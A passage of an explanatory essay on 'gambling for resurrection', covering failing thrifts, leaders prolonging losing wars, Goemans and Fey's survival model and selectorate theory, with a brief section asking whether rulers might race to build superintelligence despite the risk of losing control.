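# Gambling for resurrection: when leaders' personal stakes diverge from the nation's, and what this implies for AI

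## What is gambling for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky policy with poor average results because only an unlikely success would save the chooser's position. Economists used the phrase to describe the owners of failing banks. Political scientists then applied it to heads of government who are losing a war or their hold on power, and who put their country at risk for a small chance of success.

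Suppose a bank has assets worth 90 and debts of 100. If it closed today, the creditors would get 90 and the owners nothing. The owners could instead put all its assets into a venture that has a 20% chance of leaving the bank with 130 and an 80% chance of leaving it with 60.

| | Bank's assets | Owners receive | Creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Bet succeeds (20%) | 130 | 30 | 100 |
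| Bet fails (80%) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Average with the bet | 74 | 6 | 68 |

The venture is a bad investment because it destroys 16 of value on average. The owners still want it because it raises their expected payoff from 0 to 6. Limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders cannot lose more than they put in, keeps their payoff from falling below zero, so a bank with 60 is no worse for them than a bank with 90. The creditors' expected payoff falls by 22, of which 16 is destroyed and 6 goes to the owners.

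To protect themselves against this, creditors usually insist on a right to call in their loans or take over an insolvent borrower, as Kane (1989) points out in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*. Deposit insurance weakens that check. Insured depositors get their 100 whatever happens, so they have little reason to ask what the bank is doing with it, while the insurer's expected bill rises from 10 to 32.

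### Where the phrase comes from

The setting was the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The maturities of savings and loan associations' assets and deposits were badly mismatched, and the jump in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, report that 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured savings and loans, or thrifts, had negative earnings in 1981. Regulators merged or liquidated some of the worst cases and let many other insolvent thrifts stay open. A 1982 law then widened the range of assets that thrifts could hold. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, wrote of "zombie" thrifts. Two years later, he wrote of the "endgame gambles" that officials with short horizons found convenient to tolerate.

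Romer and Weingast applied the phrase "gambling for resurrection" to these thrifts. In their account, the owners of an insolvent thrift had little or nothing left to lose if a risky investment failed, and they kept the returns if it paid off. Taxpayers backed the insurance fund. In late 1985 the chief thrift regulator told Congress that the fund needed another $14–15 billion. By the time Congress passed a law nearly two years later, estimates of the shortfall had reached $50 billion, and by 1989 the figure was $200 billion. Romer and Weingast blamed the delay mostly on Congress, whose members intervened to keep regulators from enforcing the rules on troubled thrifts.

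It is unclear how many thrift owners really gambled. Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) lists the names then in use for the strategy, including "gambling on resurrection" and "fourth-quarter football", but argues that gambling cannot explain what many thrifts did. An owner who hoped a loan would pay off would still want a borrower who might repay it, but many thrifts did not verify loan applications, and some did not have borrowers fill them out. Akerlof and Romer conclude that such owners were looting, a surer way to profit than gambling. They paid themselves more than the thrift was worth and left the debts to the government.

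The record of individual firms gives some support to the gambling explanation. *Troubled savings and loan institutions* followed the 300 largest firms in its sample from the end of 1979 to the end of 1989 and found that only 13% recovered. In the mid-1980s those survivors kept risk to a minimum, while the firms that never recovered pursued risky, fast growth. The study also found no sign that managers of the failed firms helped themselves to more perquisites. This is slight evidence against looting, though Akerlof and Romer had owners in mind, and perquisites are only one way to take money out of a firm. But people do not always act on an incentive to gamble, and some firms in the same position chose caution.

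Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. They treat the leader as an agent who is supposed to serve the interests of the citizens, the principal. The leader knows far more than the citizens about a foreign conflict, so citizens cannot judge whether going to war was sensible at the time and have to go by how the war turned out. Threatening to remove leaders who lose wars discourages reckless leaders from starting them. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to keep fighting when well-informed citizens would stop, because stopping means losing office. Downs and Rocke call this effect paradoxical because it comes from the threat that citizens need to restrain an adventurous leader.

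### The leader's arithmetic

In the simplest version of the leader's choice, the gamble succeeds with probability *p*, and a leader who doesn't gamble stays in office with probability *s*. Suppose that victory secures office and that defeat brings the same fate as removal in peacetime. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, give keeping office a value of 1 and losing it a value of 0, so the leader's expected payoff is the probability of staying in power, which is *p* with the gamble and *s* without it. The leader gains from gambling whenever *p* is greater than *s*.

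A leader who compares only their own chances of staying in power ignores what the gamble does to the country. Suppose a leader is losing a war. If they settled now, the country would lose a province worth 10, and they would have a 10% chance of staying in power despite the anger at home. A last offensive has a 25% chance of success, which would leave the country 20 better off than before the war, and a 75% chance of failure, which would leave it 40 worse off. On average, the offensive would leave the country 25 worse off (three quarters of 40, less a quarter of 20), compared with 10 for the settlement. But it would raise the leader's chance of staying in power from 10% to 25%.

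The country should prefer the offensive only if its chance of success is above 50%, the point at which the average result of attacking is as bad as losing the province, while a leader who cares only about office prefers it at anything above 10%. If the chance is between 10% and 50%, such a leader will order an attack that the country, fully informed, would refuse.

Real leaders presumably care about more than office. Goemans and Fey say that their results still hold if the leader also cares about the outcome, and the example shows roughly how much the leader must then value office to attack anyway. On average, the offensive leaves the country 15 worse off than the settlement, but it raises the leader's chance of staying in power by 15 percentage points. A leader who feels the country's losses as fully as personal ones therefore still attacks if office is worth more than 100, or ten times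 the province. That seems like a lot for an elected politician with a pleasant retirement ahead, but less for someone who expects prison.

### When the logic applies

Anyone who claims that a leader gambled for resurrection should be able to show that four conditions held.

Gambling for resurrection requires that the leader's position already be bad. If the leader in the example had a 60% chance of surviving the settlement, the offensive, with its 25% chance of success, would be a poor bet for the leader as well. Goemans and Fey derive the general pattern from a formal model in which leaders seek risk when they face bad outcomes and avoid it when they face good ones.

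The leader's loss must also be capped, as limited liability caps the loss of a bank's owners. Suppose that a leader who settles and falls can retire quietly, while one who attacks and fails is executed. If execution is as far below retirement as retirement is below office, its value on the earlier scale is −1. The leader's expected payoff from the offensive is then *p* − (1 − *p*), and the chance of success needed to justify it rises from 10% to 55%. A harsh fate after removal therefore deters gambling only if leaders who settle and fall are spared it. Chiozza and Goemans similarly argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that leaders who expect a coup or a revolution have little to lose from conflict and much to gain, whereas the reverse is true of leaders who expect to leave by regular means such as an election.

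Leaders gamble for resurrection only when the outcome affects their tenure. That incentive is absent for a president in the last months of a final term, who cannot stay in office even after a victory, and for a monarch who would keep the throne even after a defeat. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans build their formal model around this link and around what happens to leaders who lose office.

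Finally, other people must bear most of the losses. An inventor who spends their life savings on an invention that will probably fail may be unwise, but the loss is their own. In the thrift crisis, taxpayers covered the losses, and in a war, soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm. How much of the damage a leader can safely ignore depends partly on how many people's support the leader needs. This relationship is the subject of selectorate theory, a general account of how rulers keep their supporters.

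### Explanations that look similar

Leaders take disastrous risks for other reasons too, and from outside the results can look the same.

In a diversionary war, a leader starts a conflict abroad so that the public will rally in support and forget its complaints at home. The benefit comes from the conflict itself and can arrive within days, so the ideal diversionary war is a small one against a weak opponent. A leader who gambles for resurrection needs to win, and will fight even when the chance of winning is low. Downs and Rocke's central case, a losing war that drags on, doesn't require a rally. The labels overlap in the literature: Goemans and Fey call theirs a model of diversionary war, although the leader's support in it depends on how the conflict turns out. Research on diversion also has a weakness that matters for any theory about leaders' motives. *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* (Chiozza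 and Goemans, 2004) objects that most statistical studies use countries as their unit of analysis when the theory is about individual leaders, and that almost none allow for insecurity in office and conflict to affect each other.

Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people avoid risk when they see themselves as ahead and seek it when they see themselves as behind. A leader in a losing war is behind, so the prediction is often the same as in gambling for resurrection, but for a different reason. Goemans and Fey's leader has no taste for risk where office is concerned, and would always take the option with the better chance of keeping it. They also note that prospect theory is difficult to apply in practice because scholars have struggled to say in advance where a leader's dividing line between gains and losses lies. One way to tell the two explanations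 apart would be to credibly promise that the leader keeps office after a settlement. This should end a gamble for resurrection, while a leader who cannot bear to accept a loss might fight on regardless. Prospect theory also applies to citizens, who may be just as keen as the leader to win back a lost province. In that case the gamble may still be a bad one, but the leader's interests have not diverged from theirs.

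Gambling for resurrection is also different from misjudgement. A leader who mistakenly believes that an offensive has an 80% chance of success thinks it is good for the country. A leader who gambles for resurrection can know that the chance is 25% and order the attack anyway. Both will usually lose, so defeat tells us very little about which kind of leader ordered it. A record of what the leader believed at the time about the odds and the consequences of stopping would help, but such records are scarce. A leader can also be both gambling and mistaken, because someone with every reason to want an offensive is probably not the best judge of its prospects.

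### The question about AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is harming them. A government that rushes to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it accepts some risk of losing control in return for whatever success would bring.

Success with AI might bring a ruler benefits that the nation would share less or not at all, such as a regime that no rival can overthrow, a place in history, and perhaps a longer life. Could these private gains make an AI gamble attractive to a ruler when the nation would turn it down at the same odds?

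The logic of the failing bank applies only partly to a ruler pursuing superintelligence. A ruler who expects to fall from power and sees superintelligence as the only way to hold on would be gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. A secure ruler would not be, and the motive would have to come from the size of the prize instead of the desperation that drives a leader who is losing a war. The cap on losses also differs, because a leader who loses a war may live on in exile, while losing control of a superintelligence could kill the ruler along with everybody else. The ruler's personal loss is still limited to one life and one hold on power, and both may already be worth less to a ruler who is old or expects a coup.

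## How does the risk of losing office make a leader seek risk?

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that can roughly foresee the outcome should do better by agreeing to something close to it without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls their failure to reach such an agreement the central puzzle about war. He imagines two people who must divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any division that leaves each with more than $30.

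The same reasoning works for any odds. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. A prefers a peaceful deal if it gets more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers one if A gets less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because war is costly, there is always a gap between those two numbers, which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

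Fearon's result holds only if there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about it, and the two sides can divide the prize. Leaders must also not like risk for its own sake, so that they would take half the prize over an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon compares a leader who would prefer the gamble to a "compulsive gambler" who goes on betting until the state is gone. He doubts that many such leaders have existed, though he thinks Hitler may have been one.

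Fearon's main explanations for war are that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and that they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Both treat a state as one person who gets all the gains and suffers all the harm. In a footnote, Fearon calls leaders who profit from wars while others suffer the harm "very important empirically", but leaves them out of his analysis.

### When the leader's share differs from the country's

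In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli focus on leaders whose stakes in a war differ from their country's. They measure the difference with a ratio called political bias, which is the leader's share of what the country would gain from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A ruler who owns 2% of the wealth at risk and would receive 6% of the gains has a bias of 3, while a ruler with a bias of 1 weighs a war just as the country does. The gains can include recognition and power as well as money.

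In their model, a war destroys a fraction *C* of each country's wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. A leader with bias *B* and a chance *p* of winning wants war when

*B* × *p* × *G* × (rival's wealth) > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × (own wealth).

The left side is the expected gain multiplied by the leader's bias, and the right side is the expected loss. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4. The expected gain is then 20 and the expected loss 30, so a leader wants war only if their bias exceeds 1.5.

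Even then, the other country can offer a payment to avoid war. An unbiased rival would pay up to 10, because it would lose 10 on average by fighting, and a payment of 10 is enough to satisfy any leader whose bias is 3 or less. A leader with a bias above 3 wants more than the rival will pay, so war follows even though both sides know the odds and can bargain freely. Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, provided that the side receiving it can commit to peace afterwards.

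A biased leader can benefit the citizens. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from a neighbour with an unbiased leader, without a fight. Jackson and Morelli show that when countries can make such payments, at least one of the two has a reason to choose a biased leader. If both choose leaders with a bias of 3, they go to war.

According to Jackson and Morelli, fear of losing office can push bias below 1, because a democratic leader who would fall after a defeat gives extra weight to the losses. That makes sense for a leader who is safe as long as there is peace. But a leader who will fall anyway has little more to lose from defeat and could regain office through victory, so the same fear should push bias above 1. If so, bias can change even when the leader and the constitution stay the same. A leader could enter a war more cautious than the country and, after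 two bad years, be much more reckless than it.

### Why citizens judge by results

As Downs and Rocke argue, the threat of removing leaders who lose wars restrains reckless ones but also prolongs some wars. Citizens may still want to keep the threat, because they do not know whether their leader is adventurous or timid by nature.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose victory is worth 20 to the country and defeat is worth −30. The chance of victory is 80% in half of all crises and 20% in the other half, and only the leader knows which kind of crisis the country faces. On average, a war is therefore worth 10 to the country at the good odds and −20 at the bad odds. Office is worth 10 to the leader, and starting a war brings the leader glory worth 4, whether the country wins or loses.

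A leader whose job is safe attacks in every crisis for the glory. If citizens remove any leader who loses a war, the leader stops attacking when the odds are bad, because the likely loss of office outweighs the glory, but still attacks when the odds are good. One in five of those wars still goes badly. Suppose that fighting on then has a 20% chance of rescuing a victory and an 80% chance of deepening the country's loss from 30 to 50. Fighting on is worth −36 to the country on average, compared with −30 for stopping. The leader fights on anyway, because stopping means certain removal and fighting on gives a 20% chance of keeping office.

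| | Attacks at 20% odds | Fights on when losing | Country's average result per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's job is safe | Yes | No | −5 |
| Citizens remove leaders who lose | No | Yes | +4.4 |
| Citizens see the odds and judge the decision | No | No | +5 |

The country loses 0.6 per crisis to prolonged wars but would lose 9.4 by dropping the rule, so citizens who understood this would keep it. In this example, they would do better without the rule only if the country lost an extra 100 on average from fighting on, five times the value of a victory. That threshold would be lower if reckless leaders were rare.

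The rule has other drawbacks. A leader who attacks at 80% odds has decided correctly but still loses office in about one war in six. Downs and Rocke count this as a loss for both sides, since citizens may dismiss an effective leader and a well-meaning leader may lose office after making the best possible choice. The rule can also make leaders too timid. In the example, a leader who cared nothing for glory would refuse to fight even at 80% odds, because peace is safe for the leader and war might not be. Downs and Rocke therefore look for strategies against overly passive leaders as well as overly aggressive ones. Their later book, *Optimal Imperfection?*, presents such rules as institutions that people create because they know that errors of judgment are possible.

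Fear of being held responsible may mostly restrain American presidents. Hulme (2025), in *War and Responsibility*, starts from politicians' strong incentives to avoid blame, while others often take the unilateral use of force as evidence that nothing constrains the president.

Better-informed citizens could reward good decisions instead of good luck. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev models two sources of information: politicians, who have their own motives, and the media, whose reports are noisy and may be biased. In his model, politicians' statements can enable citizens to punish a leader for a policy they would have rejected had they known what the leader knew, but only in regimes that mix democracy and autocracy, and only under fairly restrictive conditions.

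### The S-shaped curve

Full information would not necessarily solve the problem. In Goemans and Fey's model, everyone knows the odds, yet the leader still gambles.

The model starts with a conflict whose outcome, *x*, runs from 0 (the worst result for the country) to 1 (the best). The leader answers to a selectorate, which means everyone with at least a nominal say in who leads the country. It has *n* members, each of whom supports the leader with probability *s*(*x*), and this probability rises as the outcome improves. The leader needs the support of half of them to stay in office and cares about nothing else. Goemans and Fey approximate the leader's chance of survival as

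Φ[√*n* (*s*(*x*) − 1/2)].

The term *s*(*x*) − 1/2 is how far each member's probability of support is above or below one half. The factor √*n* accounts for luck mattering less in a larger group. If each member has a 40% chance of supporting the leader, a group of five produces a majority about a third of the time, and a group of 200 almost never does. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, converts the number in the brackets into a probability equal to the share of the bell curve to the left of that number, so zero becomes 50%.

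With 200 members and the simplest possible support function, *s*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives these chances of survival:

| Outcome *x* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of survival | 0.001% | 0.2% | 8% | 50% | 92% | 99.8% | 99.999% |

Plotted on a graph, these numbers form an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for bad outcomes, steep around 0.5 and nearly flat again for good ones. An improvement from 0.2 to 0.3 barely helps the leader, while one from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 42 percentage points. A leader on the lower bend gains more from a step up than they lose from an equal step down, so they benefit from taking a risk that could go either way. On the upper bend, they lose more from a step down than they gain from an equal step up, so they prefer certainty.

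Goemans and Fey let leaders choose among mean-preserving gambles, which spread out the possible outcomes without changing their average. The table compares some of these gambles with guaranteed outcomes, and also includes one gamble that lowers the average.

| Choice | Country's average outcome | Leader's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.4 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
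| Even bet on 0 or 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |
| 65% chance of 0.61, 35% chance of 0 | 0.4 | 62% |
| Certain 0.6 | 0.6 | 92% |
| Even bet on 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.6 | 54% |

If the country's outcome is certain to be 0.4, the leader will almost surely lose office, with only an 8% chance of survival. A gamble with equal chances of 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome for the country but raises the leader's chance of survival to 46%. Replacing the 0.2 with 0 lowers the country's average to 0.3 but makes no difference to the leader, who would lose office in either case.

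The leader's best mean-preserving gamble from 0.4 has total defeat as its bad outcome. If the average has to stay at 0.4, making the bad outcome worse allows the good outcome to be more likely, and total defeat is no worse for the leader than a bad defeat. So a leader with a free choice makes the worst case as bad as possible, rather than merely ignoring it.

A mean-preserving gamble leaves the country's average outcome unchanged, though it hurts a country that dislikes risk. Gambles that lower the average create a more serious conflict of interest, and a desperate leader will accept very bad ones. By the same formula, a leader facing a certain 0.4 would prefer any bet with more than about a 9% chance of reaching 0.6, even if every other result were total defeat. A bet near that threshold would lower the country's average outcome from 0.4 to about 0.05.

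The formula is an approximation that makes the curve too gentle, because it overstates the random variation in the number of supporters by at least a factor of two. An exact calculation with 200 members gives the leader about a 0.3% chance of surviving at 0.4 and a 99.8% chance at 0.6. The even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 therefore gives about a 50% chance of surviving instead of 46%, and the gain from gambling is larger than the formula implies.

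A bigger worry is that the model assumes each member decides independently. But people watch the same news and follow one another, so 200 members may behave more like 20. With 20 members, the formula gives the leader a 33% chance of survival with a guaranteed 0.4 and 38% with an even bet between 0.2 and 0.6, so the leader still prefers to gamble, but only slightly.

### Why the other side may let the leader gamble

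If a losing leader is about to do something desperate, the winning side could offer better terms to prevent it. Goemans and Fey's main result, Theorem 1, concerns when the winning side will make such an offer.

Two leaders know the expected outcome of the conflict, *x*<sub>0</sub>, where higher numbers are better for country 1. Leader 1 can offer a settlement or gamble. If leader 1 makes an offer, leader 2 can accept it, or reject it and gamble. If leader 1 gambles, leader 2 can add risk but cannot reduce it. Support for leader 1 is *s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *x*, and support for leader 2 is *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) = *α*(1 − *x*), where 1 − *x* is country 2's share. *α* measures how much the outcome matters to country 2's selectorate compared with country 1's. When *α* is below 1, the outcome matters more to country 2's selectorate, which wants a larger share before it will support its leader.

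For a large enough selectorate, there are three possible results:

- If *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>0</sub>) is above 1/2, leader 2 expects to survive and sees no reason to add risk. Leader 1 chooses whichever gamble is best for leader 1, which can mean no gamble at all if leader 1 is safe too.
- If *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>0</sub>) is below 1/2 and *α* is below 1, leader 2 gambles.
- If *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>0</sub>) is below 1/2 and *α* is above 1, leader 1 makes an offer that leader 2 accepts.

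Numbers make the role of *α* clearer. Suppose there are 200 members on each side and the expected outcome is 0.8, so country 1 is winning comfortably. Working through the model for two values of *α* gives the following:

| | *α* = 0.75 (outcome matters more in country 2) | *α* = 1.25 (outcome matters more in country 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 2's best gamble | 24% chance of 0.18, otherwise 1 | 41% chance of 0.51, otherwise 1 |
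| Leader 2's chance of survival with the gamble | 23% | 39% |
| Settlement needed to prevent the gamble | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Leader 1's chance of survival with that settlement | 8% | 95% |
| Leader 1's chance of survival if leader 2 gambles | 76% | 82% |
| Result | Gamble | Settlement |

In both columns, leader 1 could prevent the gamble by giving up part of a winning position. When *α* is 0.75, leader 2 needs such a large concession that leader 1's own people would revolt, so leader 1 would rather face a 24% risk of ruin than almost certainly lose office. When *α* is 1.25, leader 2 accepts a smaller concession, which only slightly lowers leader 1's nearly certain chance of staying in office.

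This answers Fearon's puzzle in a way he did not consider. Both leaders in the model are correctly informed, and each trusts the other to honour a deal. A settlement at 0.8 would give both countries the same average result as the gamble, with no risk, but no settlement exists that both leaders prefer to the gamble. Each leader seeks risk only over outcomes that would mean losing office. Goemans and Fey illustrate the result with Germany's decision in January 1917 to launch unrestricted submarine warfare.

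The theorem depends partly on the assumption that only leader 1 can make offers. So when leader 1 is losing, leader 2 cannot offer concessions in exchange for peace. Some of those gambles would presumably become settlements if both sides could make offers. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold under a richer form of bargaining, but they leave that analysis to others.

### How much depends on the assumptions

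The argument holds even if leaders also care about the country. A leader who values the country's outcome as the country does, and who doesn't dislike risk, is indifferent on the country's behalf to a gamble that leaves its average outcome unchanged, so even a slight concern for office is enough to make them take it. Such a leader would also take the even bet on 0 or 0.6, which lowers the country's average by 0.1, if office is worth more to them than about a quarter of the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the country. That condition is easy to meet in a quarrel over a border town but very hard to meet in a war for national survival, at least for a leader who feels the country's losses as their own.

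Goemans and Fey suggest extending their model so that total defeat could bring the leader a much worse fate than a moderate loss. If total defeat were worth −1 to the leader, the even bet on 0 or 0.6 would be worth about −0.04, less than the 0.08 from accepting 0.4. The even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 would still be attractive as long as the leader could survive a defeat of 0.2 unpunished. A harsher penalty for total defeat would therefore lead this leader to take a smaller gamble rather than accept 0.4.

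The assumption that leaders can choose any gamble they like is harder to accept. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that the ideal gamble may not exist in practice. They say leaders can create risk in a war by making a known trade-off, such as stripping one part of the front to mass troops elsewhere, or by trying something new whose effects nobody can predict. Leaders can't produce either kind of gamble on demand. This matters most for those who are far behind, because small gambles barely help them. A leader at 0.2 who bets evenly on 0.1 or 0.3 has a survival chance of about 0.1%, which is hardly better than doing nothing. Such a leader needs a gamble that could lift the outcome to around 0.5 or above. If none exists, the leader can't act on the incentive to gamble, but a new weapon or strategy with very uncertain effects could create the opportunity.

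Leaders would not need to gamble to keep office if the public could promise not to remove them for a bad outcome. Goemans and Fey agree that citizens would be better off if they could commit to sparing leaders who start from a bad position, but see no way to make the promise credible. Once the bad outcome has arrived, citizens have no reason to keep the leader.

The full-information model shows that a leader may gamble even when citizens aren't ignorant, but it doesn't explain why they punish failure. With full information, citizens learn nothing new about their leader from a defeat, so they have no reason to remove the leader if the replacement would be no better. Goemans and Fey simply assume that support falls after a bad outcome. Downs and Rocke's model might explain the fall, because when information is hidden from citizens, defeat is some evidence that the leader was reckless. Anger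 could also explain it, and perhaps describes real publics better.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, ask how citizens would decide whether to keep a leader if they could commit to a rule in advance. In their model, a leader with private information about the odds can keep the status quo or start a crisis, and the foreign country can respond by offering a settlement. Citizens do best if a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down is always less likely to keep office than one who keeps the status quo. Whether they should also punish backing down more than fighting depends on how damaging war would be. If war would do little damage, they should treat a leader who settles better than one who fights. If it would do a lot, they should treat the leader who settles worse, because a leader who would be punished for backing down gets a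 better offer, and the crisis ends peacefully.

Ashworth and Ramsay also find that citizens would gain from rewarding a leader who *loses* a war. The reward insures a leader with weak prospects against defeat, which makes the leader more willing to fight, so the foreign country offers more to avoid a war. Ashworth and Ramsay do not trust this result, because in their model nothing the leader does during the war affects who wins. If it did, a leader who expected a reward for losing would have less reason to fight well. They therefore require that winners be at least as likely to keep office as losers, and the best scheme then gives both the same chance. A leader under that scheme would have no reason to gamble for resurrection, since the war's outcome would not affect whether they kept office. But the scheme works only if citizens can commit in advance to keeping a leader who has just lost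 a war, a promise that Goemans and Fey think no public can credibly make.

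## Does dependence on a small coalition make a ruler more likely to gamble?

Unlike voters, a dictator's generals and ministers may want to keep a leader who has lost a war, because the next ruler might stop paying them. Selectorate theory builds on this difference. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it in the late 1990s and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all leaders want to stay in office, and that democratic leaders and dictators behave differently because they need the support of different numbers of people.

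### How a ruler buys loyalty

The theory describes a country by the size of its selectorate (*S*) and the size of its winning coalition (*W*), the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship with rigged elections, *S* can include every adult while *W* is a few thousand officers, officials and businesspeople. *Applications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on regime type and war, puts *W* higher in presidential democracies than in parliamentary ones with single-member districts. With two parties, a prime minister can govern with just over half the votes in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all votes. AI that did the work of soldiers and officials might shrink *W*.

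Leaders can spend money on private goods, such as cash and well-paid posts, which only their supporters receive, or on public goods, such as national defence and free speech, which reach everyone. Suppose a government has $1 billion a year to spend. Split among 1,000 supporters, it provides $1 million each, but among 10 million it provides only $100 each. If the same money could instead fund a public programme worth $300 to every resident, the 10 million would prefer the programme and the 1,000 would much prefer the cash. A leader with a large coalition therefore provides more public goods, even if they are no more public-spirited than a leader with a small one.

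Loyalty depends on the ratio *W*/*S*. A challenger who needs help to seize power can promise defectors a place in the new coalition, but cannot commit to keeping that promise. Once in power, the challenger can choose supporters from the whole selectorate, so a defector's chance of being among them is roughly *W*/*S*.

To see what this is worth to the incumbent, suppose supporters look two years ahead. The challenger offers to share out the whole budget in the first year. In the second year, the challenger will pay each coalition member what the incumbent pays now, but a defector may no longer be a member. The incumbent has to pay just enough each year to match that offer over the two years.

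| | Small coalition | Large coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalition (*W*) | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Selectorate (*S*) | 1 million | 20 million |
| Budget per supporter | $1 million | $100 |
| Defector's chance of a place under the challenger | 0.1% | 50% |
| Yearly payment that keeps a supporter loyal | $500,000 | $67 |
| Left over per supporter | $500,000 | $33 |

The ruler with the small coalition has half the budget left over, while the other leader has only a third. The ruler can spend the surplus on palaces or save it for a year when something goes wrong.

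### Paying for a war and surviving defeat

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) apply this reasoning to war in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*. They argue that because leaders with large coalitions need successful policies to stay in power, they choose more carefully than autocrats which wars to start and put more extra resources into the wars they fight.

The argument about effort is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose that victory is worth *v* to each citizen, and that a country will win if it spends its entire budget, *R*, on the war and lose if it spends nothing. Spending *R* deprives each of the *W* supporters of *R*/*W* in private goods, so they want an all-out effort only if *v* is greater than *R*/*W*. If victory is worth $500 to everyone, the 10 million supporters will give up $100 each to win, but the 1,000 supporters would rather lose the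 war than give up $1 million each.

Defeat also threatens the two leaders differently. If supporters blame their leader for the lost $500, the ruler with 1,000 supporters can compensate them all for $500,000, or 0.05% of one year's budget. Compensating 10 million supporters would take $5 billion, five times the whole budget. The leader with the large coalition cannot compensate supporters for a defeat and so needs to avoid one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect democratic leaders to start only wars they think they will win. They think this also explains why democracies rarely fight each other, since each would face an opponent that will try hard, and both leaders need to avoid losing.

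The example leaves out defeats that hurt the supporters themselves. A lost war can leave a general without an army or bring foreign troops to the capital, and a reserve fund can't make up for either. The protection the theory describes works best when failures harm people outside the coalition.

### Careless ventures and desperate ones

A ruler whose loyal, well-paid supporters can keep them in office after a failure has less reason to avoid a bad venture, but also less need to take a desperate gamble.

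The formal model in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) captures both effects. If an opportunity for an international dispute arises, the leader decides whether to take it. The leader then divides the budget among public goods, private goods and any dispute. Supporters see the results and decide whether to keep the leader.

Let *M* be the average margin by which supporters prefer the leader to a replacement, and let *σ* measure the ordinary ups and downs of politics. Without a dispute, the leader survives with probability

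Φ(*M*/*σ*),

where Φ again converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. A dispute adds uncertainty of its own, *γ*, and may change the average margin to *M*′, so the probability becomes

Φ(*M*′/√(*σ*² + *γ*²)).

The larger denominator pulls the probability towards 50%, so, as in Goemans and Fey's model, added risk helps only a leader who is likely to fall. With *σ* and *γ* both set to 1, the model gives these chances of survival:

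| Leader's position | No dispute | Dispute with the same average result | Dispute that lowers the margin by 0.4 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In serious trouble (*M* = −1) | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| Fairly safe (*M* = 1) | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| Entrenched (*M* = 3) | 99.9% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

A leader in serious trouble will accept even a dispute that leaves supporters noticeably worse off on average. According to Valenzuela Correa and Smith, democratic leaders gamble for resurrection when they are in this kind of trouble. Most of the time, they are fairly safe, with a small advantage that a foreign failure could wipe out, so they avoid disputes. An approaching election can push a leader who is already likely to lose into gambling, because supporters can then remove the leader more easily, but it doesn't give a leader with better prospects a reason to gamble.

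The entrenched ruler can start a bad war out of a grudge or for glory, rather than to stay in power. In the model, leaders may also value a dispute for private reasons, such as hawkish convictions, and they take the opportunity if this private value exceeds the value of office multiplied by the fall in their chance of survival. The worst dispute in the table lowers the fairly safe leader's chance of survival by 18 percentage points, so that leader needs a private benefit worth 18% of the value of office. The entrenched ruler loses only about 3 points, so a benefit worth little more than 3% is enough.

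Small coalitions therefore seem to make careless ventures more likely and desperate ones less likely, while the coalition holds. An autocrat's safety depends on supporters believing that the payments will continue. If they doubt this, because the money is running out or a rival looks strong, an entrenched ruler can move quickly to the top row of the table. Selectorate theory allows for this, since an autocrat who discovers during a war that their hold on power has weakened has a new reason to fight hard. How much that ruler will then risk depends partly on what happens to fallen rulers in that country.

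The model has a flaw that matters for gambling. In it, supporters who replace the leader get the same payoff however the dispute went, as if dismissing the leader undid the damage. This is reasonable if a failure shows supporters what to expect from keeping the leader. It makes less sense if the failure is a lost province, because a new leader won't have the province either.

### Why autocrats may grow bolder with time

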